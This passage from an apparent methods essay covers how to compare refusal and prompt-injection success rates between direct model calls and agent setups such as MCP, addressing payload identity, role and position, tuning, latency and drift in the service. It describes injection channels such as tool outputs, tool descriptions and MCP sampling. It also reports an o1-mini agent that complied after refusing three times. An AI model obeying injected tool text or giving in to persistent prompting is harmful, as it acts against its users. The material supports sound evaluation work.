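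This is why Gringras's pooled effects are package effects. The critic in his multi-agent scaffold is prompted mainly to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or incorrect content, and it could hardly act as a critic without such a prompt. The main experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adding a second agent from the effect of that agent's instructions.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gets further. It held the number of calls fixed and varied the instructions. Six models answered 300 items from the bias benchmark, once in a direct call and then in three chains of four calls each. The instructions in the chains ranged from minimal to an aggressive review for bias. Averaged over the models, accuracy was about 92% both for the direct call and for the chain with minimal instructions. It fell to 88% with moderate instructions and 83% with aggressive ones. On this benchmark, then,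 the extra calls cost about half a point and the aggressive wording about nine more. (The wording did harm because models began to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer.)

*Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that the length of the chain doesn't cause the effect. The bias results fit this, since the minimal chain changed no model's score by more than 4 points. But the conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because on 300 truthfulness items Llama 4 scored 69.0% in the direct call and 79.3% in the minimal chain. Gringras ran no significance tests on these comparisons.

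### A ladder of arms

The chain with minimal instructions is an intermediate arm. It differs from the direct call in the number of calls and from the aggressive chain in the wording, so the two changes can have separate estimates. The same idea works for MCP. Instead of comparing a plain chat with a complete MCP agent, researchers can run a series of arms that adds one thing at a time. The refusals in this table are invented, for 100 harmful requests that go into all five arms:

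| Arm | What it adds | Refusals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Only the system prompt and the request | 85 | |
| Chat with tools declared | Tool definitions, though nobody runs the calls | 80 | −5 |
| Function-calling loop | The application runs the calls, returns the outputs and lets the model continue | 62 | −18 |
| Loop through a neutral proxy | A separate program runs the same tools | 61 | −1 |
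| MCP | An MCP client and server replace the proxy | 60 | −1 |

Write p for the refusal rate in each arm. The total gap is then the sum of the steps:

p(MCP) − p(chat) = [p(tools) − p(chat)] + [p(loop) − p(tools)] + [p(proxy) − p(loop)] + [p(MCP) − p(proxy)]

Here the total difference is −5 − 18 − 1 − 1 = −25 points. A study with only the first and last arms would report that an MCP agent's refusal rate is 25 points lower than a chatbot's. That number would be correct, but only one of the 25 points would be due to the protocol, and even that point could easily be chance.

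The proxy is a small program that receives a tool call, runs the same function the application would have run, and returns the same output without using MCP. It reproduces the trip to another process, including the delay and possible connection errors. The proxy and MCP arms therefore differ only in MCP's own features, including any change the host makes to the text. For example, if the host puts a server's name in front of each tool's name, the change would appear in the recorded requests. If the requests in the two arms are identical, a large gap in refusals points to a fault in the experiment, such as a change in the service between runs.

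A plain harmful request can be tested in all five arms. An injection hidden in a tool's output can be tested only from the function-calling loop onward, because the earlier arms don't return tool outputs. A model without working tools can refuse a bank transfer but can't carry one out, so refusal rates can be compared across all the arms, while success rates for attacks that need an action are meaningful only from the loop onward.

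The measured effect of each addition also depends on the order in which the researchers add components. Suppose a planning prompt lowers refusals only when the model has tools. The whole drop then appears when the researchers add the second of the two, whether that is the prompt or the tools. When such an interaction is likely, a two-by-two design that tests all four combinations is more informative than a single sequence.

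Researchers don't always need all five arms. To claim only that MCP is easier to attack than function calling, they need just the loop, proxy and MCP arms. They need the two chat arms to claim that a model is safe as a chatbot but unsafe as an agent.

### Comparisons of chatbots and agents

Several well-known studies make the second kind of claim, and they cover the steps between chatbot and agent to very different degrees.

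*AgentHarm* has two arms. Its authors rewrote some of the malicious tasks as requests that a model can answer in one reply without tools, and compared refusal rates:

| Model | Agent | Chat | Agent, with jailbreak | Chat, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
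| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

The paper describes refusals as systematically higher in chat. This holds in seven of the eight comparisons, but with the jailbreak, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate is 18 points lower in chat. The number of tasks is also unclear, because the paper gives 76, but most of these percentages are impossible with 76 tasks and all of them are possible with 44. If 44 is right, the gap without a jailbreak is three tasks for each Claude model and ten for GPT-4o.

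The wording of the requests is a bigger problem for attributing the gap in refusal rates to the architecture. The chat versions ask for text instead of actions, so the request changed together with the tools and the loop. Some of the gap could come from the chat versions sounding more harmful, or more like the requests that models learn to refuse in training. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a refusal rate from a chat benchmark is a poor estimate of how often an agent will refuse similar work.

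Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap and did more to explain it. Their test suite, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, each with a matching chat request. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and attempted 74% of the tasks as a browser agent. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were extreme cases. The GPT-4 Turbo agent attempted 67% of the tasks, while the agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%.

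The team then tested two possible causes separately. In one arm, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request to imitate the long inputs that agents handle. Only Gemini's ASR rose. In another, they gave the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, and used the browser versions of the requests. The models resisted about as well as in plain chat. The rewording of the requests is therefore also unlikely to explain the large gap, since the full agent received the same versions.

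So most of GPT-4o's gap appears between a model with dummy tools and the complete agent. The complete agent adds the system prompt of the OpenHands agent framework, a text description of the web page, a history of past actions, and up to ten steps. Kumar and colleagues think the likely cause of the gap is that safety training didn't cover agentic settings. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate it from the effects of these additions.

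The number of steps could matter more than it seems. The paper includes the log of an agent, built on o1-mini, that was told to open an account with fake personal details. The model refused three times in a row, but the framework continued after each refusal, and the model then started to fill in the form. This agent had up to ten chances to comply, while a chatbot has one. As a rough illustration, a model with an independent 12% chance of complying at each step would have a 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%, chance of complying at least once in ten steps. That is close to the 74% that GPT-4o reached, but the match is partly a coincidence, because real steps aren't independent and 12% is a share of requests, not a probability per step. A comparison should report the refusal rate at the first step as well as over the whole run, so that the two arms can be compared on the same number of chances.

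Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, came closest to testing every step from a standalone model to a full agent. They started with GPT-4o alone and added the components of a web agent one at a time. The design is right for the question, but the test set had only ten requests, each run three times. The standalone model clearly denied every harmful request, while the agent did so in only 16 of 30 runs (53.3%). The other 14 runs must come from at least five different requests, so a single unusual request probably doesn't explain the overall drop. The contribution of each component is much less certain, because one request that changes in all three runs moves the rate by 10 percentage points.

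Coding agents show a gap in the same direction. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Saha and colleagues found that wrapping a model in a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

Newer models may show a smaller gap between the agent and chat arms. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a test that gives browser agents the attacker's goal word for word, without any persuasion. The ASR was 1.2% for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tasks and framework differ from those in BrowserART, so this figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 74%. But if an agent refuses nearly every plain request, a chat arm can't refuse many more, and the experiment will find almost no gap whatever effect the architecture has. Adversarial prompting raised GPT-5.4's ASR to 29.2% on the same platform, which leaves room for a larger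 difference between the arms.

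## Keeping the payload identical

A direct-call arm with the right model, tools and prompts still needs the same attack as the architecture arm. "Identical payload" can mean three things. The experiment script can send the same bytes in both arms. The model can receive the same tokens (the chunks of text it processes) in a message with the same role and at the same place in its input. Or the attacker can put the same effort into each arm, even if the texts differ. Maloyan and Namiot list "Same injection payloads used" among their controls, presumably meaning the same bytes.

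### How the same bytes become different input

Take the harmless string `Say "hello" and stop.`, which has 21 characters. In the direct-call arm, the script puts it in the user's message. In the architecture arm, a tool returns it. The script starts from the same 21 bytes each time, so a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes) is the same for both. Several ordinary steps can still change what the model reads:

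| Step | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| The tool returns its result as JSON, which escapes quotation marks | `Say \"hello\" and stop.`, with two extra backslashes |
| The host cuts off long tool outputs | `Say "hello"`, or nothing, if the string was near the cut |
| The host labels the message as a tool result | The same characters, but as tool output instead of a user's request |
| The chat template, which turns the list of messages into one text, adds tool definitions | The same characters, but after perhaps 3,000 tokens of definitions |

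None of these steps is specific to MCP. A function-calling application that returns JSON also escapes the quotation marks. A step distorts the comparison only when it happens in one arm and not the other.

The template's markers can affect whether a model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that all the models it tested refused fewer harmful instructions when the markers after the instruction were missing. Both arms should therefore use the same template as well as the same wording.

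### Effects of role and position

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, placed the same malicious instruction, byte for byte, in a user message, the system message, or a tool's description or output. A validator in their case generator enforced the match. They ran 98 cases on ten open-weight models, five of which they call agent-native because the developers advertise training for tool or agent use.

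| Where the instruction was | ASR, agent-native models | ASR, other models |
|---|---|---|
| User message, no tools registered | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| User message, tools registered | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| System message | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Tool description or output | about 41% | about 42% |

For the agent-native models, the tool channel looks 16.5 points more dangerous than a chat without tools, but it is 11.6 points less dangerous than a chat with the same tools. Qwen3 Next 80B is the extreme case, complying with 16.0% of the instructions in a chat without tools, 83.7% in a chat with tools, and 41.5% through the tool channel.

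Some of the jump between the two chat arms may come from scoring. A language model judged most of the answers in the arm without tools, while a program checked for the malicious tool call in the arm with tools. The judge also missed some successes that a human labeller had marked. The payloads didn't quite match either, because the user-message versions leave out the sentence that says when the attack should trigger.

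Syed and Yasaei also report that agent-native models followed 53.3% of the instructions in tool descriptions and only 6.7% of those in tool outputs. They consider this their cleanest evidence, but it compares 50 cases of one kind with 24 of another, so some of the gap could come from differences between the cases.

Message boundaries matter too. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied harmless conflicts, such as two instructions that ask for different spellings of a field name. When both instructions were in one message, the 14 models tested followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. Splitting the instructions into two messages lowered that share by 20 to 61 percentage points. An architecture that merges a document into the user's message could therefore get different results from one that sends the same document separately.

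The same experiment shows how a chat template can confound a comparison. In tool-calling and file-writing tasks, an operator's policy won 6 to 49 points less often in the real system message than as labelled text in a user message. But the templates put the tool definitions into the system or developer message, so changing the policy's role also changed its position relative to those definitions. The experiment can't separate the effect of role from the effect of position.

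An injected instruction inside a longer document is often most effective at the end. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same payload in different positions. In tool-use tasks with GPT-4o, the payload succeeded 39.5% of the time at the start of a document or record, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. GPT-5.4 showed almost no difference by position in coding tasks (12.6%, 11.1% and 13.0%). *ToolHazard* (2026) found higher attack success in the later fields of a tool's response, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that text at the bottom of a paper influenced Gemini-3-Flash more than text higher up. A host that adds a few lines of metadata after each tool result could therefore lower the attack success rate just by moving the payload away from the end.

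In most of these injection tests, the injection worked best in the last position. When Laddha and colleagues tested conflicting instructions, models followed the first instruction most often within a single message, but across two messages they followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Because the effect of position varies, researchers can't correct for unequal positions afterwards with a standard adjustment and have to keep the positions equal in the experiment itself.

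The measured effect of a message's role also depends on what it is compared with. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 which code belonged to an item and planted a wrong one. The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it was in a tool result, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test, but never when it was in an earlier assistant message. In a third experiment, Bronder announced the records in advance and put both the plain text and the tool result in the final user turn. Plain text then misled the model in 60 of 60 trials and the tool result in 57 of 60, so the earlier gap may not mean that models trust tool results more.

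Models also differ in how much the placement of the same content affects them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models a conversation history with harmful content and an instruction to continue it. In the finance scenario, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the history was in the assistant role and less than 2% of the time when it was in the tool role. The role barely affected Gemini's answers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) put eight question-and-answer exchanges before the test question, either as chat turns or as plain text in one user message. A biasing cue changed 19 of 41 answers from Llama-3.1-8B after the chat turns and none after the plain text. However, this comparison was unplanned, and the effect was weaker in Gemma-2-2b.

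Role and wording are hard to separate completely. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), a model can infer a message's role from its markers or its style, since short instructions are likely to come from users and JSON from tools. So if one arm wraps the payload in JSON, the model might treat it more like tool output, whatever its official role.

Filters outside the model can also cause differences in ASR. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a safety filter on the model Pixtral 12B using the same payload, once as text and once as an image. The filter cut ASR from 45% to 0% for text, but only from 60% to 59% for images. A filter that scans user messages but not tool results could produce the same pattern in a comparison of architectures.

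### Checking what the model read

Most of these differences show up if researchers compare the inputs that reached the model.

1. Save the full input of every model call. For an open-weight model, this is the text that the chat template produces. For a hosted model, it is the final API request.
2. Find the payload in that input, hash it, and compare the result with the hash of the original. Record the role of the message that contains it.
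3. Remove the payload from both inputs and compare the rest line by line.
4. Report the number of tokens in the payload, before it and after it, for each arm.

If the hashes differ, undoing the JSON escaping will show whether the escaping was the only change. If the text still differs, researchers need to decide whether the remaining differences belong to the architecture. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for recording what goes into each message, by role, which could help researchers publish the layout of long inputs.

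With hosted models, the check is incomplete because, as Laddha and colleagues point out, providers add system prompts and process the input in ways that users can't see. Bronder left a trial unscored if the provider's reported token usage didn't match a pattern he had registered in advance. This can catch a truncated input or an extra prompt, but not a change that leaves the count the same.

The line-by-line comparison also gets harder as a run goes on, because the model's answers become part of its input and soon differ between the arms. Researchers can compare the first input that contains the payload, or give the model a fixed history. Bronder used a fixed history, with a tool call and its result written in advance, so no tool ran during the test.

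Sometimes the payload never reaches the model, because the agent didn't open the file or the host cut the text off. For attacks that work only if the model reads the payload,

P(success) = P(read) × P(success | read)

Suppose the model reads the payload in 90% of runs in one arm and follows it in 20% of those runs. In the other arm, it reads the payload in 45% of runs and follows it in 40% of those. ASR is 18% in both arms, although the model in the second arm is twice as likely to follow a payload it has read.

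Guo and colleagues checked whether the exact payload appeared in the text the agent retrieved, and mostly report success among the runs where it did. This is useful, but the remaining runs may not be comparable. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its coding runs, so its success rates for those files come from a few unusual runs. A comparison of two arms should report the share of runs in which the model read the payload, ASR over all runs, and ASR among the runs in which it did.

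### When the architecture rewrites its input

An architecture can also change the test case as part of its normal operation. For example, the map-reduce scaffold in *Safety Under Scaffolding* dropped the answer options before passing sub-questions to separate model calls (the workers). Gringras logged the inputs of 150 map-reduce runs on three models and searched them for signs of the options, such as "(A)" or "Choices:".

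| Model call | Inputs with option markers |
|---|---|
| Decomposition into sub-questions | 75 of 150 |
| First worker | 0 of 150 |
| Second worker | 3 of 148 |
| Third worker | 5 of 125 |
| Final answer | 75 of 150 |

Only half of the decomposition inputs have markers, presumably because the totals include items that never had options. The workers almost never saw the options, so they answered an open question, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice. Keywords from the system prompt appeared in every worker input, so a researcher who checked only the system prompt would have missed the problem.

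To see how much the missing options mattered, Gringras ran a variant that added them to every worker's prompt. The variant used 100 items each from the truthfulness and social bias benchmarks, which had the largest losses. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
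| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across all five models, the safe share falls from 85.4% to 68.1% with map-reduce and rises to 78.4% when the variant restores the options. The variant therefore recovers 10.3 of the 17.3 points lost, leaving 7.0. This is only a rough measure of the effect of the missing options, because the variant also told the workers to consider them and Gringras ran it separately. The models also differ a lot, with Opus recovering 91% of its loss and Llama 4 none.

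Whether the lost options count as part of the architecture's effect depends on the claim being made. Gringras calls the drop "operationally real" because anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will see it, but he doesn't take it as straightforward evidence of weaker alignment. Most users don't add lettered options to their questions, so for a claim about ordinary use, the recovered 10.3 points are mostly an artefact of the test format.

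If the scaffold splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless, a worker that sees only one part has little reason to refuse. The scaffold would split a real harmful request the same way, so in this case the loss of context is part of the architecture's effect. Showing every worker the full request would remove part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

A cut-off for long tool outputs affects real inputs, but a developer could raise the limit without changing the architecture. If the cut-off stops an attack, this is due to that host's configuration, so the result counts towards the package effect but not the protocol effect.

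A change is generally an artefact if it wouldn't happen to real inputs. If it would, researchers still need to ask whether the same architecture could be built without it. When the answer is unclear, they can run a variant without the change, as Gringras did, and report both results.

### Attacks that exist in one arm only

Some attacks have no equivalent in the other arm. In an attack through MCP sampling, for example, a server sends its own prompt to the host's model. Maloyan and Namiot report an ASR of 67.2% for this attack and correctly leave the direct-call cell empty.

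The paper doesn't make clear whether its overall figures include the sampling attacks. The unweighted average of the MCP rates is 53.7% without them and 57.1% with them, and the reported 52.8% matches neither. The paper lists its cases by source benchmark, not by attack type, so readers can't tell how many were sampling attacks.

The difference between 53.7% and 57.1% would matter. With the sampling attacks included, the gap between the arms would grow from 27.3 to 30.7 points, although the direct-call arm had faced no new attack. It would be worse to count the missing direct-call result as zero. If sampling attacks made up a share s of the cases, the gap would be

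27.3(1 − s) + 67.2s

or about 37 points with a quarter of the cases. The researchers could make the gap almost as large as they liked by adding more attacks that only one arm allows.

A sampling request can carry text in the user role, so researchers could construct a partial counterpart by putting the same text in a user message in the direct-call arm. This would test whether the model responds differently to the text, but not whether the architectures are equally exposed, because an attacker who controls only a tool can't normally write the user's message.

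Such substitutes can change the result by themselves. In Syed and Yasaei's experiment, one group of attacks uses one tool's description to attach an instruction to another tool. A plain chat has no second tool, so they turned the instruction into a "by the way" remark in the user's message. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed nearly all of these remarks, and its ASR for this group was 43.1 points lower through the tool channel than in chat. That difference may partly measure how the model reacts to such remarks. Maloyan and Namiot report a rate of 19.7% for cross-server attacks in their direct-call arm, so they must also have built some equivalent of the attack, but they don't describe it.

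The main comparison should contain only the cases that both arms can run. A separate table can list attacks that only one arm can run, with their ASR, the number of cases and the access the attacker needs, but without a difference between arms or a combined total.

### Fixed payloads and tuned payloads

An attacker rarely stops at the first wording. If researchers improve a payload by testing it in one arm, they will tend to keep whatever works there, even if it doesn't work in the other. In this invented example, three wordings of the same attack have these success rates:

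| Wording | Direct-call arm | Architecture arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |

The average ASR across wordings is 33% in both arms. Researchers who pick the wording that works best in the architecture arm will choose the second and find that the architecture raises ASR by 30 points. If they tune on the direct-call arm instead, they will choose the first wording and find that the architecture lowers ASR by 30 points. If they search separately in each arm, they will get 50% in both.

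Chance makes this worse, because when researchers pick the best of many wordings from a few runs each, the winner has usually also been lucky. Its success rate in the arm they tuned on therefore looks too high, so they should measure the final rates on new cases.

Tuning can be less obvious than an automated search. The new cases that Maloyan and Namiot wrote for MCP include cross-server attacks, where the gap between the arms was largest. If they revised those cases until the attacks worked with MCP, some of that gap could come from the revision. The paper doesn't say whether they did.

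It is hard to measure such a bias by comparing two different models. Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against GPT-4o. On kinds of attack it hadn't trained on, the attacker succeeded 59.1% of the time against GPT-4o and 33.3% against GPT-5.4. Tuning to GPT-4o may explain some of the drop, but GPT-5.4 is also harder to attack, and three standard attack templates failed against it every time. Using the same model in both arms of an experiment avoids this problem.

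The simplest solution is to use fixed payloads, which the researchers choose before running either arm and don't change afterwards. Each text in one arm then has an identical match in the other, so the comparison shows whether the architecture changes the model's response to a given text. But the texts may be poor attacks. If nearly all of them fail in both arms, the experiment will find no difference, even if a more persistent attacker would find one.

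Researchers can give the attacker an equal search budget in each arm instead of identical payloads, to measure how well an attacker with the same resources would do against each. They use the same search method, starting texts and feedback in both arms, and stop after the same number of attempts. They then freeze the payloads and test them on cases not used in the search. The payloads will differ between the arms, but each pair can still share the same task and attack goal.

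The search method has to be the same because it affects the result. Guo and colleagues gave several ways of choosing where to place a payload the same number of attempts. With one attempt in the tool-use tasks, a simple ranking from earlier results succeeded 53% of the time and GPT-5.4's own choice 42%. The unit used to limit the search matters too. One attempt may take ten model calls against an agent but only one against a direct-call arm, so the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. Researchers should fix the unit in advance and also report usage in the other units.

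When researchers search for payloads separately in each arm, it helps to then run every frozen payload in both arms. If each payload works best in the arm where it was tuned, tuning is affecting the results. If both sets work better in the architecture arm, the search is much less likely to explain the difference.

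## Latency, run order and changes in the service

Two arms with the same model, tools, prompts and payloads can still differ in timing. A tool call usually takes longer through MCP than through a direct function call. The arms may also run on different days, and the provider may change the service in between. Researchers can match the delays by making the direct-call arm wait, and they can control for changes in the service by alternating runs between the arms.

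A language model computes each token from the tokens before it and computes nothing while it waits for a tool. If the tool returns the same text after 10 milliseconds or 10 minutes, the model has the same input. Delay can therefore affect a refusal only indirectly, by changing the text the model reads, the number of turns it gets, or the system that runs it.

### How a delay can change the result

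Some hosts add the time to each message. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested agents with and without such timestamps in more than 1,800 conversations, in which they had to decide whether to rely on earlier information or call a tool again. Even with timestamps, their decisions matched human preferences poorly. The study didn't measure refusals, and MCP's typical extra delay of 24 milliseconds would change a timestamp in whole seconds in only about 2.4% of cases. Running the arms on different days is a larger risk because it puts different dates in their prompts. Giving both arms the same simulated clock avoids both problems.

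Timeouts matter more. If a tool is too slow, the host may give up and pass the model an error message instead of the result. If the payload was in that result, the model never reads it, and the attack fails even though the model didn't refuse. A host may also retry a tool call, which can carry out an action twice, or retry a model call, which gives the model another chance to comply.

The slowest calls cause the timeouts, so the median delay is a poor guide to how often they happen. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on making agents faster, measured the delay of web tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The median was 1.19 seconds, but the 95th percentile was 70 seconds. With a 60-second limit, at least 5% of those calls would time out. If timeouts were independent, about 40% of ten-call runs would have at least one.

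Delay also matters if the agent has a fixed amount of time for the whole task. The number of rounds it can complete is roughly

N = T / (t_model + t_tool)

where T is the time allowed, t_model is the model's time per round and t_tool is the tool's. As *Timely Machine* (2026) points out, tool delay largely determines N when the tools are much slower than the model. An agent with fewer rounds has fewer chances to comply and may not finish a long attack. A limit on the number of steps avoids this, because delay doesn't use up steps.

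Some environments change while the agent is waiting. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) tested agents in simulated physical environments. Methods that had performed well did worse once their computing time counted as delay. Security tests can avoid this effect by using tools with fixed data.

If an agent calls several tools at once and the host adds each result to the context as it arrives, even a few milliseconds' delay can change the order of the results. *ChronosAttack* (2026) delayed tool results without altering them and found that their order of arrival could change an agent's decision, though the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and task. A host can prevent this by waiting for all the results and adding them in a fixed order.

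Delay can also influence human judges who watch the answers arrive. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Nov, 2026) reports that people who waited 2 seconds rated answers as less thoughtful and useful than people who waited 9 to 20 seconds. Judges should therefore work from saved transcripts.

### How large MCP's delay is

Maloyan and Namiot measured a median MCP delay of 12.4 milliseconds over standard input and output (stdio) and 23.7 milliseconds over HTTP. They put the time for one model call at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, so the MCP delay is 0.6% to 4.7% of that time.

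The model's own response time varies far more than that. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) measured several providers' APIs over five days and found large variation within and between days. On one day, Llama 3.1 405B responded faster than the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B. A typical MCP delay is therefore very unlikely to explain a gap of 17 to 42 points in attack success. Maloyan and Namiot also report finding no significant effect of latency on refusals.

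However, MCP's delay depends on the setup. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *MCP Bridge*, measured three ways of reaching the same kinds of servers:

| Setup | Mean delay per tool call |
|---|---|
| stdio connection that stays open | 0.5–1.1 ms |
| New server process for every call | 5.0–6.7 ms |
| Their HTTP proxy, one client | 2.3 ms |
| Their HTTP proxy, 50 clients at once | 43 ms |

A cold start of the proxy and its four servers took 8.7 seconds. An experiment that restarts everything before each test case could therefore begin every run with a long delay, even if later calls take a millisecond.

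Security features add to the delay too. In *ACLE-MCP*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) added checks on the server that runs each tool call, which raised 95th-percentile latency by 25.7% over ordinary authorisation. Maloyan and Namiot give only medians for MCP's delay, so readers can't tell how slow the slowest calls were or whether any timed out.

### Matching the delays

Maloyan and Namiot don't say whether the simulated delay in their direct-call arm was fixed or varied between calls. A more complete procedure has five steps.

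1. In a pilot run of the architecture arm, record the time from the moment the host receives the model's tool call to the moment the result is ready for the model. Keep separate records for each tool, and for first calls and later ones.
2. In the direct-call arm, draw a target time L at random from the records for the same tool. Run the function, note how long it took (t), and wait for the remaining L − t before returning the result.
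3. Use the same timeout, retry rule and error message in both arms. If the recorded call timed out, make the direct call time out as well.
4. Log every delay, timeout and retry in the main experiment.
5. Compare the two arms' medians, 95th and 99th percentiles, and numbers of timeouts.

The subtraction in step 2 matters because the function takes time in both arms. Suppose a database query takes 10 milliseconds and the same query through MCP takes 24. Adding 24 milliseconds to the direct call would bring it to 34, making it slower than the MCP call. If t is longer than L, the direct-call arm can't match that draw, and the researchers should record how often this happens.

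Drawing the direct-call arm's delays from the whole latency distribution keeps the slow calls. A hypothetical server might answer 95% of calls in 20 milliseconds and the other 5% in 40 seconds. If the host has a 30-second limit, 5% of calls in the architecture arm will time out. A direct-call arm with a constant 20-millisecond delay would match the median but never time out.

Slow calls often come in groups, for example while a server is overloaded, and independent draws do not reproduce this pattern. Replaying the delays of a whole recorded run in order preserves the groups. Replay works best when the runs have similar numbers of calls, since a run with more calls than the recorded one will use up the recorded delays.

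### Testing larger delays

Researchers can test whether delay matters in their own setup by running the direct-call arm with no delay, with the matched delay, and with 10 and 100 times that delay. The table uses Maloyan and Namiot's median for HTTP and assumes that each round has one 2-second model call and one tool call.

| Delay | Time per tool call | Share of a 2-second model call | Complete rounds in 60 seconds |
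|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 0% | 30 |
| Matched | 23.7 ms | 1.2% | 29 |
| 10 times | 237 ms | 12% | 26 |
| 100 times | 2,370 ms | 119% | 13 |

The same cases should go into all four conditions, in random order. If refusals barely change at 100 times the delay, the matched delay is unlikely to explain a gap between the arms. This assumes that a longer delay has at least as large an effect as a shorter one, which is reasonable for timeouts and time limits but less certain for the order in which results arrive.

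If refusals change only at the longest delay, the cause should be visible in the logs. For instance, that delay may have exceeded a timeout that the matched delay never reached. Dividing the effect at 100 times the matched delay by 100 would then give a wrong estimate of the matched delay's effect, because a timeout has no effect until a call reaches the limit.

If results differ between no delay and the matched delay, but the difference disappears at longer delays, it is probably due to chance or a fault in the code that adds the delay. If the recorded inputs are the same under both conditions and no call timed out, the delay itself had almost no way to affect the answer.

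When a tool's latency has a long tail, researchers may need to limit the multiplied delays. Multiplying SPORK's 95th-percentile latency by 100 would give a delay of nearly two hours.

### Delay as part of the architecture's effect

Matching the delays removes any effect that MCP has by being slower, so researchers may also want the unmatched comparison, which they can include by adding a third arm.

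Let R be the refusal rate. Then

R(MCP) − R(direct, no delay) = [R(MCP) − R(direct, matched)] + [R(direct, matched) − R(direct, no delay)]

Suppose the model refuses 62 of 100 requests in a direct call without added delay, 60 in a direct call with the matched delay and 57 through MCP. The refusal rate falls by 5 percentage points in total, 2 from the delay and 3 from everything else that differs. The dose test already includes direct calls with and without the matched delay, so this split needs no extra runs if the test covers all the cases.

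The −2-point effect would apply only to servers with similar delays. A server on the same machine could remove most of it, and a distant or overloaded one could increase it.

### Changes in the service over time

Server load at the model's provider, a fallback to another model or a new version can also change the computation. MCP's small delay has little influence on any of these, but if the arms run at different times, they can be exposed to different conditions.

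Load can affect a model's output because providers process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations, which occasionally changes a word. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts on three small models in batches of different sizes. Automated scoring found a change in 0.51% of the safety results. One person then reviewed 63 apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

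Even if all those changes went in the same direction, they would move a refusal rate by less than 0.2 points. A larger test with 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%, but it relied on automated scoring, so these figures probably include some false changes. More changes went from compliance to refusal (159) than the reverse (81). Researchers who run their own models may be able to prevent such changes. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed with the standard software and none with a setting that makes the calculations independent of the batch. All this evidence comes from small models, so the rates may differ for large commercial ones.

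Performance might also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no steady rise or fall, but attributed 20.3% of the variance to repeating patterns, whose highest and lowest points differed by about 14% of the scale. They suspect server load is the cause but didn't test this.

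The evidence for these patterns is weaker than it looks. The analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at a 5% significance threshold, so we would expect about four significant results from random noise alone, and the study found six. The study also measured accuracy on a single question, which may not be a good guide to refusals.

Fallback to another model would be more serious. A host or gateway may switch models when the first is slow or unavailable, and if it switches after a timeout, the slower arm will get the substitute more often. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, raise the possibility that some providers switch to lighter models at peak times. Researchers should turn off any fallback they control, because the model name in the response may not reveal a substitution. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026),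 which reached its models through a gateway, notes that the returned name is only what the gateway reports.

The evidence for unannounced changes is better. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its first output token. A lasting shift suggests a change in the model, software or hardware. They detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. At the Fireworks rate, an endpoint has roughly an 8% chance of changing during a two-week experiment, but only about a 0.03% chance in any given hour.

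A change in the service can be large enough to reverse a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, which allowed the provider to substitute a newer version. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

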